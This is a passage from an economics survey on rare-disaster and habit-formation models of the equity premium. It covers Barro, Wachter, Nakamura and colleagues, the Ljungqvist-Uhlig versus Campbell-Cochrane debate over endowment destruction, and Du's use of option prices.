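GDP is an imperfect measure because the theory concerns consumption, which often falls further than GDP in wartime as military spending grows. Barro and José Ursúa therefore assembled long-run consumption data, often for countries and years that earlier statistics had skipped. They lowered the threshold for a disaster to 10 percent and counted 125 consumption disasters in 28 countries and 183 GDP disasters in 40 countries. Consumption fell by 22 percent on average and GDP by 21 percent, and the average disaster lasted a little under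 four years. The probability of entering a disaster was about 3.6 percent a year, twice the earlier figure, mostly because the lower threshold admits many smaller events. The smaller events make little difference to the premium, and a γ of about 3.5 matches the data.

The worst falls in consumption were much larger than any in the United States. Russian consumption fell by 71 percent during the First World War, the revolution and the civil war, and by 58 percent in the Second World War. The largest American fall was 21 percent, in the Great Depression.

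### Why share prices move when risk aversion does not

If p and γ are constant, the ratio of share prices to dividends never changes. The basic model predicts that, before allowing for company debt, consumption growth and share returns have the same standard deviation. In Barro and Ursúa's data, the standard deviation was 6.4 percent for consumption growth and 31.7 percent for share returns, and company debt explains only part of the difference.

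One remedy is to let the probability of disaster, p, change over time. With γ = 4 and historical disaster sizes, each percentage point of p adds about 3.4 percentage points to the premium. Cochrane's range of 1 to 11 percent for the premium would then require p to vary between roughly 0.3 and 3.2 percent a year.

With CRRA utility, share prices can rise when disasters become more likely, whereas in reality they usually fall when people become more worried about the economy. In Barro's 2006 calibration, shares cost 9.7 times annual earnings with no disasters, 19.6 times when the disaster probability p is 1.7 percent and 37 times when p is 2.5 percent. A higher p makes shares less attractive relative to safe debt, but it also makes people want to save more in every form, and the second effect is stronger when γ is above one.

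The cause is the double role of γ, which also produced the absurd interest rates in the first section. Under CRRA, γ measures aversion to risk and also fixes the intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES), which measures how readily people move consumption between dates when interest rates change. The IES must equal 1/γ, or 0.25 when γ = 4. Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil developed recursive preferences, which let the two numbers be set separately. When consumption growth is unpredictable and p is constant, the equity premium depends on γ and not on the IES, so the formula above still holds. But the IES determines whether share prices rise or fall when disasters become more likely, and they fall if it is above one. Barro's 2007 paper uses an IES of 2, based on a study of how households respond to differences in taxes on investment income. With his parameters, a permanent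 rise in p from 1.7 to 2.5 percent lowers the price–dividend ratio from 20.7 to about 19.

Jessica Wachter's *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?* (2013) models a yearly probability of disaster, p, that moves continually, with occasional sharp rises that fade slowly. Risk aversion is constant at 3. The IES is only 1, but a rise in p still lowers share prices because dividends fall by more than consumption in a disaster. Share prices can therefore swing widely even in decades without a disaster.

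Changes in p also add to the premium. Under recursive preferences with γ above 1/IES, people dislike learning that the future has become more dangerous, even if their consumption today is unchanged. Shares lose value when such news arrives, so investors require an extra return for holding them. Because a high p means both low prices and a high premium, low prices tend to precede high returns, as they do in the habit model.

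In Campbell and Cochrane's model, required returns rise because consumption has been disappointing, whereas in Wachter's they rise because people expect worse to come, even if consumption has not changed. Wachter's model fits better with Cochrane's observation that news about dividends is essentially uncorrelated with changes in required returns, but it needs an additional variable, p, that nobody observes directly.

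### Slow falls and partial recoveries

Barro's model treats a disaster as an instantaneous and permanent loss, although the actual declines took years and some countries recovered quickly. Critics argued that this exaggerates the risk. Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2010) tested this criticism in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, using annual consumption in 24 countries since 1890. They separated each country's consumption into a long-run potential level, a temporary gap caused by disasters, and ordinary noise. A disaster could lower the potential level, widen the gap or do both, and they estimated the size of each effect from the data.

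The average disaster reached its trough after about six years, with consumption about 30 percent lower. Consumption later recovered roughly half of the fall, leaving a permanent loss of about 15 percent. Disasters varied widely, however. The Second World War permanently lowered French consumption by only about 7 percent, while South Korea's long disaster from 1940 to 1960 lowered its consumption by 48 percent. The Great Depression in the United States was close to the average, with a 26 percent fall and a 14 percent permanent loss.

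A separate test in Barro's 2007 paper also suggests that large losses often last. If economies always returned to a fixed trend, uncertainty about future GDP would grow little after the first few years. In the United States it did grow slowly, because GDP happened to return to its earlier trend after the Depression and the war. But across 19 rich countries it grew about as fast as if every shock were permanent. Both sets of results are consistent with partial recovery but not with a complete return to trend.

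Nakamura and colleagues then calculated the equity premium for different kinds of disaster, using an IES of 2. Their target was 4.8 percent, the historical premium after removing the effect of company debt.

| Kind of disaster | Premium with γ = 6.4 | γ needed for a 4.8% premium |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, with partial recovery | 4.8% | 6.4 |
| Gradual and permanent | 10% | 4.4 |
| Sudden and permanent | 47% | 3.0 |

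Recovery halves the premium. Shares are claims to dividends far into the future, so their price falls less if most of those dividends will return to normal. The gradual decline reduces the premium even more, for two reasons. First, share prices crash when people realise that a disaster has begun, but consumption reaches its lowest point several years later, so the loss on shares does not coincide with the highest marginal utility. Second, people who expect consumption to keep falling want to save, and their demand for shares limits the crash. If the IES were well below one, this wish to save would be so strong that shares would rise at the start of a disaster, whereas they usually fall.

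Even with recovery, disasters account for about nine-tenths of the premium in this model. The model's 90 percent interval for the required γ is 5.3 to 7.8, which is higher than Barro's 4 but below the limit of ten that Mehra and Prescott considered generous. These results weaken the claim that disasters explain the premium with very ordinary risk aversion. A person with γ = 6.4 would give up about 43 percent of their consumption to avoid a coin flip that would raise or lower it by half.

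### What ending disaster risk would be worth

Robert Lucas argued in 1987 that eliminating all uncertainty about aggregate consumption would bring only a trivial benefit. Barro replied in his 2007 paper, published in final form in 2009, that Lucas's model could not explain why investors demand such high returns for bearing that uncertainty, and that estimates of its cost should come from models that roughly match asset prices. Using the version of the disaster model with recursive preferences, he concluded that society would give up as much as 20 percent of GDP every year to eliminate disasters, and about 1.5 percent a year to eliminate ordinary fluctuations.

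In this model, lifetime utility depends only on current consumption and the price–dividend ratio, so the calculation uses that ratio. In Barro's baseline, with γ = 4 and an IES of 2, the ratio is 20.7. Setting p to zero while keeping average growth the same raises it to about 23.7. With an IES of 2, the level of GDP that leaves people equally well off is proportional to the inverse square of the ratio, and (20.7/23.7)² is about 0.76. People would therefore permanently give up 24 percent of GDP to eliminate disasters. The rounder figure of 20 percent comes from this baseline result.

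The result depends heavily on risk aversion:

| γ | Worth of ending disasters, % of GDP a year | Worth of ending ordinary fluctuations, % of GDP a year | Equity premium in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.0 | 1.65 | 5.9% |
| 3.5 | 16.1 | 1.30 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 11.8 | 1.12 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.3% |

Barro would disregard the last two rows because the premium there is too low to match the data, which leaves 16 percent as his lower figure. The IES matters less. With γ = 4, reducing it from 2 to 0.25 lowers the value of ending disasters from 24 to 17 percent. If ending disasters also raises average growth, because the economy no longer suffers the losses, the 24 percent rises to 32.5 percent. These figures exclude deaths, injuries and illness.

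The assumption of sudden and permanent losses probably matters most. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the welfare cost of fluctuations is closely related to the equity premium, and conclude that their gradual, partly temporary disasters have a substantially lower welfare cost than Barro's for the same preferences. They do not give a figure to replace the 20 percent, but the premium in their model is a tenth of what sudden and permanent disasters would produce at the same γ, so the difference could be large.

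Barro's figures also imply that, for small changes, a society with these preferences would accept about one additional percentage point of annual disaster risk for one additional point of annual growth. Raising expected growth by 0.1 percentage points a year is worth 2.1 percent of GDP, and raising the annual probability of disaster by 0.1 points does about as much harm, once we include its effect on average growth. This rate applies to disasters like those of the twentieth century, with an average fall of 29 percent. A larger collapse would require much more growth to compensate for it.

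### Can anyone measure the probability?

Some economists call disaster risk "dark matter" because models rely heavily on it and nobody can see it. The complaint is strongest against models in which p varies. Inferring p from share prices and then using it to explain those prices is circular. The inferred values also depend on what researchers assume about preferences, and they differ between studies. Wachter's highest estimate for the United States is 14 percent, in 1920. A 2021 study by Barro and Gordon Liao, which used option prices, put the US probability at 42 percent in 2008, though no consumption disaster followed there.

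Huang, Jin and Zhou, in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, avoid this circularity by estimating p only from consumption data, for 42 countries and as far back as 1833. Their model extends Nakamura and colleagues' approach. Each country has an index of danger that drifts back towards a normal level but can jump after an unexpected event, during a world disaster or after a domestic disaster, and the world as a whole has a similar index. The estimated probability of a world disaster exceeds 50 percent in 1914–16, 1931 and 1940–44, and the method does not classify the recession of 2007–09 as a world disaster. They use asset returns only afterwards, to find the γ that matches the premium. They get 5.2, which is between Barro's 4 and the 6.4 of Nakamura and colleagues.

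Their index also helps to predict long-term share returns, including in data not used to estimate it. This is better evidence for the theory than a probability chosen to fit prices, although consumption data alone cannot show whether investors at the time saw the danger coming. Huang and colleagues cite other researchers' attempts to detect such danger early. A 2024 study by Roberto Marfè and Julien Pénasse combines macroeconomic, political and financial variables to forecast very bad outcomes for consumption, and earlier work uses credit booms, international crises and newspaper front pages. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2016 survey in which 45 percent of American respondents said concern about economic disasters was a very or extremely important influence on how much they invested in shares.

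Estimates of the average probability of disaster vary much less than estimates for particular years. Barro's 1.7 percent, Barro and Ursúa's 3.6 percent and the 2.8 percent of Nakamura and colleagues differ partly because the studies define disasters differently. All three assume that countries face similar risks, so that German or Korean history is evidence about the risk in the United States. The long American period without a disaster is consistent with this assumption. Nakamura and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen country has a 12 percent chance of avoiding disaster for 72 years, and that at least one of their 24 countries would probably do so.

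The worst disasters are harder to measure, because an economy that is almost completely destroyed is unlikely to leave statistics. Barro and Tao Jin addressed this in 2011 by fitting a power law to the recorded falls. Let z be normal consumption divided by consumption in the disaster, so that a fall of one half means z = 2. Under a power law, the chance that a disaster exceeds a given z is proportional to z^(−α), while marginal utility is proportional to z^γ. If γ is at least as large as α, the rise in marginal utility outweighs the decline in probability and the equity premium is infinite. According to Barro and Ursúa's review, the estimate of α was 4.2 for consumption and 3.5 for GDP, with standard errors of about one. Because this method gives more weight to disasters larger than any on record, a γ of about 3 was enough to match the premium. Barro's original γ of 4 would make the premium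 infinite under the GDP estimate and very large under the consumption estimate.

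## What happens to habit when consumption collapses?

Combining habits with rare disasters seems an obvious next step, because people with a habit should fear disasters even more than people without one. In *The Habit Habit*, Cochrane works through a small model in which people whose consumption has fallen close to habit base their choices only on a bad outcome that has a 1 percent chance. They behave much as if they thought a disaster had become more likely.

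The combination causes problems because Campbell and Cochrane designed their rule for habit around the small changes in consumption found in postwar data. In a disaster, consumption falls by much more than its entire surplus over habit, so the model's prediction depends on how far habit falls during the disaster. Two versions of the rule that give nearly the same results for an ordinary bad month give results that differ by a factor of about 150,000 when consumption suddenly falls by 18 percent.

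### Consumption below habit

Suppose first that habit depends only on past consumption, so it cannot change on the day of a disaster. At the long-run surplus ratio of 0.057, any sudden fall of more than 5.7 percent takes consumption below habit. A fall of 18 percent would leave the person from the earlier examples with $40,937 a year and a habit of $47,150. The utility function gives no sensible value when consumption is below habit. With γ = 2 it equals −1/(C − X), which goes to minus infinity as the surplus C − X falls to zero and is positive when the surplus is negative. The formula would therefore give this person higher utility than a billionaire, whose utility is slightly negative.

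Slower declines cause the same problem. For comparison, *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation* (Ljungqvist and Uhlig, 2009) uses a conventional linear habit, a weighted sum of the previous period's habit and consumption, with weights that give the same long-run surplus ratio as Campbell and Cochrane's model. With those weights and annual steps, consumption that falls by 3 percent a year drops below habit in the second year. If consumption only stopped growing, habit would overtake it in about four years, because habit would keep rising towards the old trend. A habit this close to consumption, starting from its long-run value, would also exceed consumption in the Great Depression and the other disasters that Barro and Ursúa counted.

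Setting habit further below consumption would avoid the failure, but it would also remove most of habit's effect. For consumption to stay above an unchanged habit after a fall of 71 percent, as in Russia, S would have to exceed 0.71. With γ = 2, curvature would then be less than 3 instead of 35.

Habit preferences of the kind that Sundaresan introduced require spending to stay above habit. Guasoni, Huberman and Ren (2015), in *Shortfall Aversion*, call this unreasonable for individuals and for institutions that live off an endowment, since spending cuts are painful but do happen.

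Campbell and Cochrane avoided the problem by letting habit fall at once when consumption does. In their 1995 working paper, they stressed as an advantage that the stochastic discount factor never turns negative, which it could do in many earlier habit models. With a negative factor, people would pay to avoid receiving money in some circumstances.

This solution requires habit, which normally adjusts over years, to drop at the moment of the disaster. In the example, it has to fall by more than 13 percent, from $47,150 to less than $40,937.

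### A month of fasting

Campbell and Cochrane missed a consequence of letting habit move at once. They had written that more consumption is always socially desirable and that habit never moves in the opposite direction to consumption. Six months after their paper appeared, Lars Ljungqvist and Harald Uhlig circulated *On Consumption Bunching under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation* (1999), arguing that people with these preferences would benefit from bunching their consumption instead of spreading it evenly. They developed the point in their 2009 paper, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published a final version in 2015, with a reply.

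In their 2009 paper, Ljungqvist and Uhlig considered a government that can destroy some of the goods available in a given month but cannot save them for later. They simulated 200 years of data 100 times, using the original monthly model and parameters, and compared people's welfare with and without the policy. They expressed the difference as the permanent percentage increase in consumption that people would need without the policy to be as well off as with it. The table shows the results when the government destroys part of consumption in one month of every year.

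| Share of that month's consumption destroyed | Gain, typical starting conditions | Gain, starting at S̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 9.0% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| 15% | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| 20% | −8.1% | 6.0% |

Consuming 10 percent less for one month a year would benefit a society as much as a permanent increase of nearly 16 percent in consumption. Destroying 20 percent is harmful on average, because typical starting conditions include economies where S is already very low, and a month of severe shortage is terrible for them.

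The gain comes from the recovery after the fast. In the monthly model, the sensitivity λ takes its value at the start of each month and applies to the whole change during that month. We can follow one fast of 10 percent from the long-run surplus ratio, stating monthly amounts at annual rates:

- **The fall.** The sensitivity is 16.5. Consumption falls by 10.5 log points, so s falls by 1.74 and S drops from 0.057 to 0.010.
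- **The rebound.** With S so low, the sensitivity has risen to 36. Consumption regains its 10.5 log points, so s rises by 3.8, more than twice what it lost. S jumps to about 0.46.

| | Consumption | Habit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fast | $50,000 | $47,150 | $2,850 |
| During the fast | $45,000 | $44,551 | $449 |
| After the rebound | $50,000 | about $27,000 | about $23,000 |

Most of the decline in habit happens when consumption recovers. People suffer badly for a month, and then their old income feels like great wealth for years because S returns to normal slowly.

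This also explains why the frequency of fasting hardly matters. Fasting every second year gives the same gain of 15.9 percent, and fasting once a decade still gives 13.4 percent. After a fast, S stays above its usual cap of 0.094 for about ten years. The sensitivity is zero while S is above the cap, so further fasts during that time do not affect S.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig also looked for the best policy in a version of the model without random shocks. The government would destroy output about every 25 years, typically for about a month and never for more than three. The surplus ratio, S, would occasionally reach 9 million. S can exceed one only if habit is negative, and at 9 million, habit would be about minus 9 million times actual consumption. The calculation set no upper limit on S, so it allowed habit levels that have no sensible interpretation.

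The underlying oddity also arises without a government. In simulations of the ordinary model, consumption growth is above average in half of all months. In roughly a quarter of those months, habit ends up lower than it would have been if consumption had grown at its average rate.

The result also undermines Campbell and Cochrane's comparison of external and internal habit, which assumed that people consume what the economy produces each month. Ljungqvist and Uhlig point out that people who understood how their own habit worked would choose to fast, and so depart from that path. The gains would be larger if people could store goods instead of destroying them. Saving a tenth of output and consuming it in a binge every other month would be worth more than a permanent 30 percent rise in consumption.

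Ljungqvist and Uhlig presented this as a warning about the preferences, not as advice to governments. They also anticipated the reply, noting that the effect might disappear in a continuous-time version of the model.

### Two rules for a sudden fall

Campbell and Cochrane (2015), in *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction*, confirmed the result but found that it disappeared when they shortened the time step. They let consumption fall a little every day for 30 days and recover the same way over the next 30, recalculating λ each day. Destroying output was then always harmful. If they had kept λ at its value from the start of each month, even a daily simulation would have reproduced the gain from destroying output.

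A shorter time step does not end the argument. Ljungqvist and Uhlig could answer that the government should destroy output for just one day. Campbell and Cochrane could then let S adjust every hour, and the gain would vanish again. The disagreement is about what happens when consumption jumps, that is, changes by a large amount instantly. The original model has no jumps, so its equations do not specify which value of λ applies to a jump. There are two natural choices.

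**The left-limit rule** uses the sensitivity that held just before the jump. (Mathematicians call the value just before a jump its left limit.) Writing s₀ and s₁ for the log surplus ratio before and after:

s₁ − s₀ = λ(s₀) × Δc

**The continuous-limit rule** treats the jump as a continuous change that happens extremely fast. Sensitivity rises as consumption falls, and each small piece of the fall has a larger effect on s than the piece before it. The change in s then solves:

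∫ ds/λ(s) = Δc, with the integral running from s₀ to s₁

The two rules are identical for very small changes. They differ most clearly when consumption falls and immediately recovers. Under the left-limit rule, the sensitivity is low during the fall and high during the recovery, so S ends higher than it started. Under the continuous-limit rule, S retraces its path and ends exactly where it started.

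Campbell and Cochrane do not say that one rule is correct in every model. If share prices can crash faster than investors can sell, for example, the left-limit rule is the right way to model investors whom the crash bankrupts. For habit, they prefer the continuous-limit rule and give several reasons:

- A jump should have the same effect as a continuous change that is almost as fast, since no data could distinguish the two.
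- Two falls of 10 percentage points in immediate succession should have the same effect as one fall of 20. Under the left-limit rule they do not.
- Habit already responds at once to consumption in their model, so it would be odd if S could not keep up.
- The left-limit rule implies that a government could make everyone better off by cutting off the electricity for a millisecond. Campbell and Cochrane agree with Ljungqvist and Uhlig that a gain of this kind is pathological.

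The last reason has an implication for disasters that the reply does not discuss. If a sudden fall in consumption left S higher than a fast continuous fall would, a quick but continuous recovery could then raise S above its starting point, and people would have gained from the episode. To rule this out, a sudden fall must push S at least as low as the continuous-limit rule does. Requiring that fasting never be beneficial therefore makes a lasting collapse much more painful.

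The argument for this rule is also weaker for a collapse than for a brief interruption. In an earlier draft, Campbell and Cochrane asked whether habits adjust "while the house is burning down", but set the question aside because the continuous-limit rule was enough to remove the puzzle. Anyone who uses the model to judge a collapse has to answer it.

### A lasting fall of 18 percent

Neither side calculated the effect of a large, permanent fall in consumption, but we can calculate it from the 1999 formula for λ(s). Suppose the surplus ratio is at its long-run level and consumption instantly falls by 20 log points, or 18 percent.

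Under the left-limit rule:

- The sensitivity is 1/0.057 − 1 = 16.54, so s falls by 16.54 × 0.20 = 3.31.
- S drops to 0.057 × e^(−3.31) = 0.0021.
- Marginal utility is (S·C)^(−2), so it rises by a factor of e^(2 × (3.31 + 0.20)), or about 1,100.

The continuous-limit rule requires an integral. With λ₀ and λ₁ for the sensitivity before and after, the result is:

Δc = −S̄² × [λ₁ − λ₀ + ln(λ₁/λ₀)]

- Setting Δc to −0.20 gives λ₁ = 76.6, so the sensitivity more than quadruples during the fall.
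- From the formula for λ(s), s is then 9.27 below its long-run value, and S is about 0.000005.
- Marginal utility rises by a factor of e^(2 × (9.27 + 0.20)), or about 170 million.

Campbell and Cochrane's printed formula for this integral appears to contain an error. It lacks the minus sign and gives the logarithm a different weight, so S would rise when consumption falls. The error does not affect their argument, which relies only on the path being reversible. We can check the corrected version by dividing the fall into equal pieces and applying the left-limit rule to each. Marginal utility is multiplied by 49,000 with two pieces, 1.3 million with four and 55 million with twenty. The factor approaches 170 million as the pieces become smaller.

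Under CRRA with the same γ of 2, the factor is 1.5. The next table compares sudden falls of different sizes.

| Sudden fall in consumption | CRRA, γ = 2 | Habit unchanged | Left-limit rule | Continuous-limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 log point (1%) | 1.02 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 log points (4.9%) | 1.1 | 48 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 10 log points (9.5%) | 1.2 | undefined | 33 | 640 |
| 20 log points (18%) | 1.5 | undefined | 1,100 | 170 million |
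| 35 log points (30%) | 2.0 | undefined | 220,000 | 2 × 10²¹ |

*Factor by which marginal utility rises, starting from S = 0.057*

The last row is about the size of the average disaster in Nakamura and colleagues' estimates, although their disasters take years to unfold.

The person who used to consume $50,000 now consumes $40,937. Under the left-limit rule, habit falls to $40,852, which leaves a surplus of $85. Under the continuous-limit rule, the surplus is 22 cents. Habit falls by more than 13 percent under both rules, and the difference in marginal utility comes entirely from the size of the surplus.

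We therefore cannot simply add disasters to the 1999 model. Suppose an 18 percent collapse has a 1.7 percent chance each year, Barro's estimate for disasters in general. A dollar delivered after the collapse is so valuable that it accounts for most of the price of any asset that would still pay. A safe bond promising one dollar next year costs 99 cents in the original model. With the collapse included, it would cost about $20 under the left-limit rule and nearly $3 million under the continuous-limit rule. A model with both habits and disasters needs a milder response to large falls, such as the one in *How Bad Will the Potential Economic Disasters Be?* (2008), where S^(−γ) rises only in proportion to the size of the jump.

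Real disasters usually take years, and a slower fall makes the problem worse. If consumption falls steadily by 20 log points over four years, the continuous-time version of the model multiplies marginal utility by about 50 billion at the end. This is because S depends on the shortfall from trend, which is almost 28 log points after four years without normal growth. The gradual recovery of S offsets only part of the extra shortfall. With annual steps the factor is about 200 million, so the length of the time step matters greatly even when consumption never jumps.

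### Why share prices do not settle the matter

Campbell and Cochrane used asset prices to set their parameters, but those prices are little help in choosing between the two rules, which are almost indistinguishable in the conditions that the model describes. In a typical bad month, consumption falls short of trend by one standard deviation, or 0.43 percent. If the surplus ratio starts at its long-run level, marginal utility then rises by a factor of 1.16 under the left-limit rule and 1.17 under the continuous-limit rule. A fall of 20 log points in one month is 46 standard deviations, which would never appear in a simulation based on a bell curve. Campbell and Cochrane report that the choice of rule makes no difference to the model's description of asset prices and consumption.

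The only comparable fall in consumption in the American data is the Great Depression. The model exaggerates the drop in share prices in that period, so it may overstate the effect of large falls in consumption. But numerical error could explain part of the exaggeration, and the comparison used different parameters, chosen to match data going back to the late nineteenth century.

Those parameters matter as much as the rule. With their lower γ of 0.7 and higher long-run surplus ratio, a sudden fall of 20 log points multiplies marginal utility by about 6 under the left-limit rule and about 60 under the continuous-limit rule. These are plausible numbers for a severe depression. But Ljungqvist and Uhlig show that when γ is below one, the possible gain from destroying output in the monthly model is unbounded, so the left-limit rule is even harder to defend with these parameters.

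Campbell and Cochrane end their reply by cautioning against drawing conclusions from simplified models "far beyond the range of phenomena for which they were developed". They were writing about the supposed benefits of fasting, and they add that the model's welfare implications can be changed without changing any asset price. The caution applies equally to the enormous welfare loss that their preferred rule assigns to a collapse. The same theory of share prices implies that an 18 percent collapse multiplies marginal utility by as little as 6 or as much as 170 million, depending on the rule and the period used to choose the parameters.

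## What do models with both habits and disasters find?

Economists who add disasters to a habit model mostly replace Campbell and Cochrane's rule for the surplus ratio with one that responds less sharply to large falls in consumption. Under the new rule, an 18 percent collapse multiplies marginal utility by about 4, compared with 1,100 or 170 million under the two versions of the original rule. These models match much of the behaviour of share, option and bond prices. However, a model with disasters and no habit also fits option prices well, so option prices are weaker evidence for habit than they first appear.

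### A milder rule for habit

The replacement comes from Menzly, Santos and Veronesi (2004), in *Understanding Predictability*, who wanted a habit model that they could solve with formulas. They set γ = 1, so that curvature is simply 1/S, and wrote a rule for 1/S instead of the logarithm of S. *How Bad Will the Potential Economic Disasters Be?*, a 2008 draft by the economist Du Du, extends this rule to other values of γ and adds disasters. It uses the variable G = S^(−γ), which is the part of marginal utility that comes from habit, because (S·C)^(−γ) = G × C^(−γ). The rule for G is:

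dG = k(Ḡ − G)dt − a(G − G_min) × (surprise in log consumption)

Here dG is the change in G over a short time dt, Ḡ is the long-run average of G, k is the speed at which G returns to that average, and a measures sensitivity to surprises. G_min is the lowest value G can take, which caps S.

G rises in proportion to the fall in log consumption under the new rule. Under Campbell and Cochrane's rule, log S moves in proportion to the fall, so S^(−γ) grows exponentially with the size of the fall. The new rule also gives an exact formula for the price–dividend ratio, which avoids the grid errors that Wachter found in the original model.

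Du's main estimates are γ = 1.21, Ḡ = 32.8, G_min = 26.3 and a = 55.3, with disasters that reduce consumption by 17.6 percent, or 19.4 log points. If G starts at its average:

- S is 32.8^(−1/1.21) = 0.056, almost the same as in Campbell and Cochrane's model, and curvature is 1.21/0.056, or about 22.
- The disaster adds 55.3 × (32.8 − 26.3) × 0.194 = 70 to G, which rises to about 103.
- S drops to 0.022 and curvature rises to 56.
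- Marginal utility rises by a factor of (103/32.8) × e^(1.21 × 0.194), or about 4.

Someone who consumed $50,000 before the disaster now consumes about $41,200, of which about $900 is above habit. Under Campbell and Cochrane's rule, an almost identical fall left $85 or 22 cents above habit.

The next table extends the calculation to other sudden falls and compares it with the utility function that Barro used.

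| Sudden fall in consumption | Du's rule | CRRA, γ = 4 | Campbell and Cochrane, left-limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 17.6% | 4.0 | 2.2 | 900 |
| 30% | 7.6 | 4.2 | 270,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 16 | 36 billion |
| 71% | 65 | 141 | over 10^18 |

*Factor by which marginal utility rises, starting from average conditions*

For moderate disasters, Du's preferences imply about twice as large a rise in marginal utility as Barro's. The rises are similar when consumption falls by half, and Barro's preferences imply the larger rise for the worst disaster on record, Russia's 71 percent fall. So a model can include habit without making a collapse unimaginably bad.

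This moderation depends on Du's use of the left-limit rule. Under the continuous-limit rule, a 17.6 percent disaster would multiply marginal utility by about 11,000 with the same parameters. Du's equation also oddly implies that even an enormous collapse would leave risk aversion unchanged if it came in good times, when G is at its minimum, because G − G_min would be zero.

The curvature figures of 22 and 56 are less reliable than the factor of 4, because asset prices depend only on proportional changes in G. Multiplying G, Ḡ and G_min by the same number would change S and curvature but no asset price. This is why the estimate of 32.8 for Ḡ has a standard error of 57.8. It is a practical example of Pohl's result that asset prices do not identify curvature.

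### Why options reveal something about disasters

We cannot infer how large a disaster investors fear from the equity premium alone, because a stronger habit combined with a smaller disaster would produce the same premium. Du therefore also used evidence from options.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a set date. A put on the S&P 500 index with a fixed price 8 percent below the current level insures against larger falls. Traders call it out-of-the-money because using it today would lose money. An at-the-money put fixes the price at the current level, so it pays after even a small fall.

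Traders quote option prices as implied volatility, which is the volatility that would justify the price if the logarithm of share prices followed a bell curve. If it did, puts with different fixed prices would all have the same implied volatility. But since the crash of October 1987, out-of-the-money puts have had much higher implied volatility than at-the-money puts, a pattern called the volatility smirk. Du measured the smirk as the gap between the two implied volatilities for options with 30 days to run.

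| Source | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 options, 1988–2005 | 10.4 |
| Barro's model, with a 37% disaster every 60 years | more than 18 |
| Barro's model, with disasters half as large | about 13 |
| Menzly and colleagues' habit model, no disasters | 3.1 |
| Campbell and Cochrane's habit model, no disasters | negative |

Du tried other parameters for the two habit models while keeping the equity premium realistic, but the gap never exceeded 6 points. In these models, share prices move a little at a time in response to small surprises, so a crash within a month is very unlikely and insurance against one is cheap. Barro's model has the opposite problem because its crashes are so severe that insurance against them is expensive, while share prices are otherwise so calm that at-the-money options are too cheap.

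Combining habits and disasters can therefore work. Habit accounts for much of the equity premium and the everyday volatility, and one can then infer the size of the disasters from the smirk. When Du left out the puts furthest out of the money, the estimates of disaster size became very imprecise, which confirms that most of the information about it comes from those puts.

### How large the estimated disasters are

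Du estimated three versions of the model, which differ in how dividends relate to consumption. The last column shows the result of the calculation above for each version.

| Dividends | Fall in consumption | Average interval | Fall in share prices | Rise in marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to consumption | 17.6% | 50 years | 56% | 4.0 times |
| Separate from consumption | 13.5% | 64 years | 36% | 6.4 times |
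| A stable long-run share of consumption | 15% | 36 years | 51% | 3.5 times |

Shares fall by much more than consumption because investors become more risk averse just as dividends drop. In the first version, the equity premium is 6.0 percent even though average curvature is only 22, about half of what Du calculates for Campbell and Cochrane's model. Habit has to account for less of the premium because part of it comes from fear of disasters.

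These estimates are rough. In the first version, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in consumption runs from about zero to 32 percent, and the estimated frequency of disasters is no more precise. The third version narrows the interval for the fall to about 9 to 21 percent. Statistical tests reject all three versions because they underprice options of every kind. In the first version, implied volatility is about 7 points too low for both at-the-money options and options struck 8 percent lower, so the model matches the gap between them but not the level. Du attributes the underpricing to unusually turbulent share prices from 1996 to 2005, the years used for the estimates.

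Du concluded that American investors expected a crisis worse than the Great Depression within about 50 years. Du was comparing the estimated disaster with the worst single year of the Depression, when consumption fell by 9.9 percent. Barro prefers to measure from peak to trough, and by that measure American consumption fell by 21 percent in the Depression, more than any of the three estimates.

Du (2011) published the model in *General equilibrium pricing of options with habit formation and event risks*. The abstract presents it as an explanation of option prices and omits the estimates of disaster size that were the draft's main result. The range of 13.5 to 17.6 percent therefore has only the draft as its source.

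### Corporate bonds

A similar disaster helps to explain what companies pay to borrow. About 1.8 percent of companies with a Baa credit rating, which is near the bottom of the range that investors consider safe, default within five years. Lenders lose 59 percent of their money on average when a company defaults, so they need only about 0.2 percentage points of extra interest a year to break even. But insurance against such defaults costs about 1.07 points a year.

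Christoffersen, Du and Elkamhi (2013), in *Rare Disasters and Credit Market Puzzles*, attribute the difference to the timing of defaults. They assume that consumption falls by 15 percent every 50 years on average, and their model produces an extra interest rate of 1.14 points. The model does less well for the safest companies, rated Aaa, where it produces 0.07 points compared with about 0.19 in the market. With their parameters, a disaster raises curvature from 34 to about 123 and multiplies marginal utility by about 4.3, close to the result from Du's draft.

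They took the size of the disaster from Nakamura and colleagues' estimate of the permanent loss in a typical disaster, rather than choosing it to fit bond or option prices. This makes the model's match to those prices more impressive than if it had been fitted to them. However, they chose the strength of habit to produce a realistic equity premium, and once disasters were in the model they had to halve the sensitivity that Menzly and colleagues had used.

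The calibrated default rates also imply that companies with these ratings default only in disasters. In reality some default in ordinary years, and lenders would demand less compensation for the risk of those defaults. The published version, *Rare Disasters, Credit, and Option Market Puzzles*, reports that the model also matches the interest rates on riskier bonds and on slices of pooled debt.

### Recessions instead of disasters

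Habit models may be able to explain option prices without disasters on this scale. In *Asset Return Dynamics under Habits and Bad-Environment Good-Environment Fundamentals*, Bekaert and Engstrom (2015) keep preferences close to Campbell and Cochrane's but let the risk of bad news change over time. Each month, consumption receives one shock that is occasionally very good and another that is occasionally very bad. The bad shocks are stronger in some periods, and a bad shock today raises the risk of further ones.

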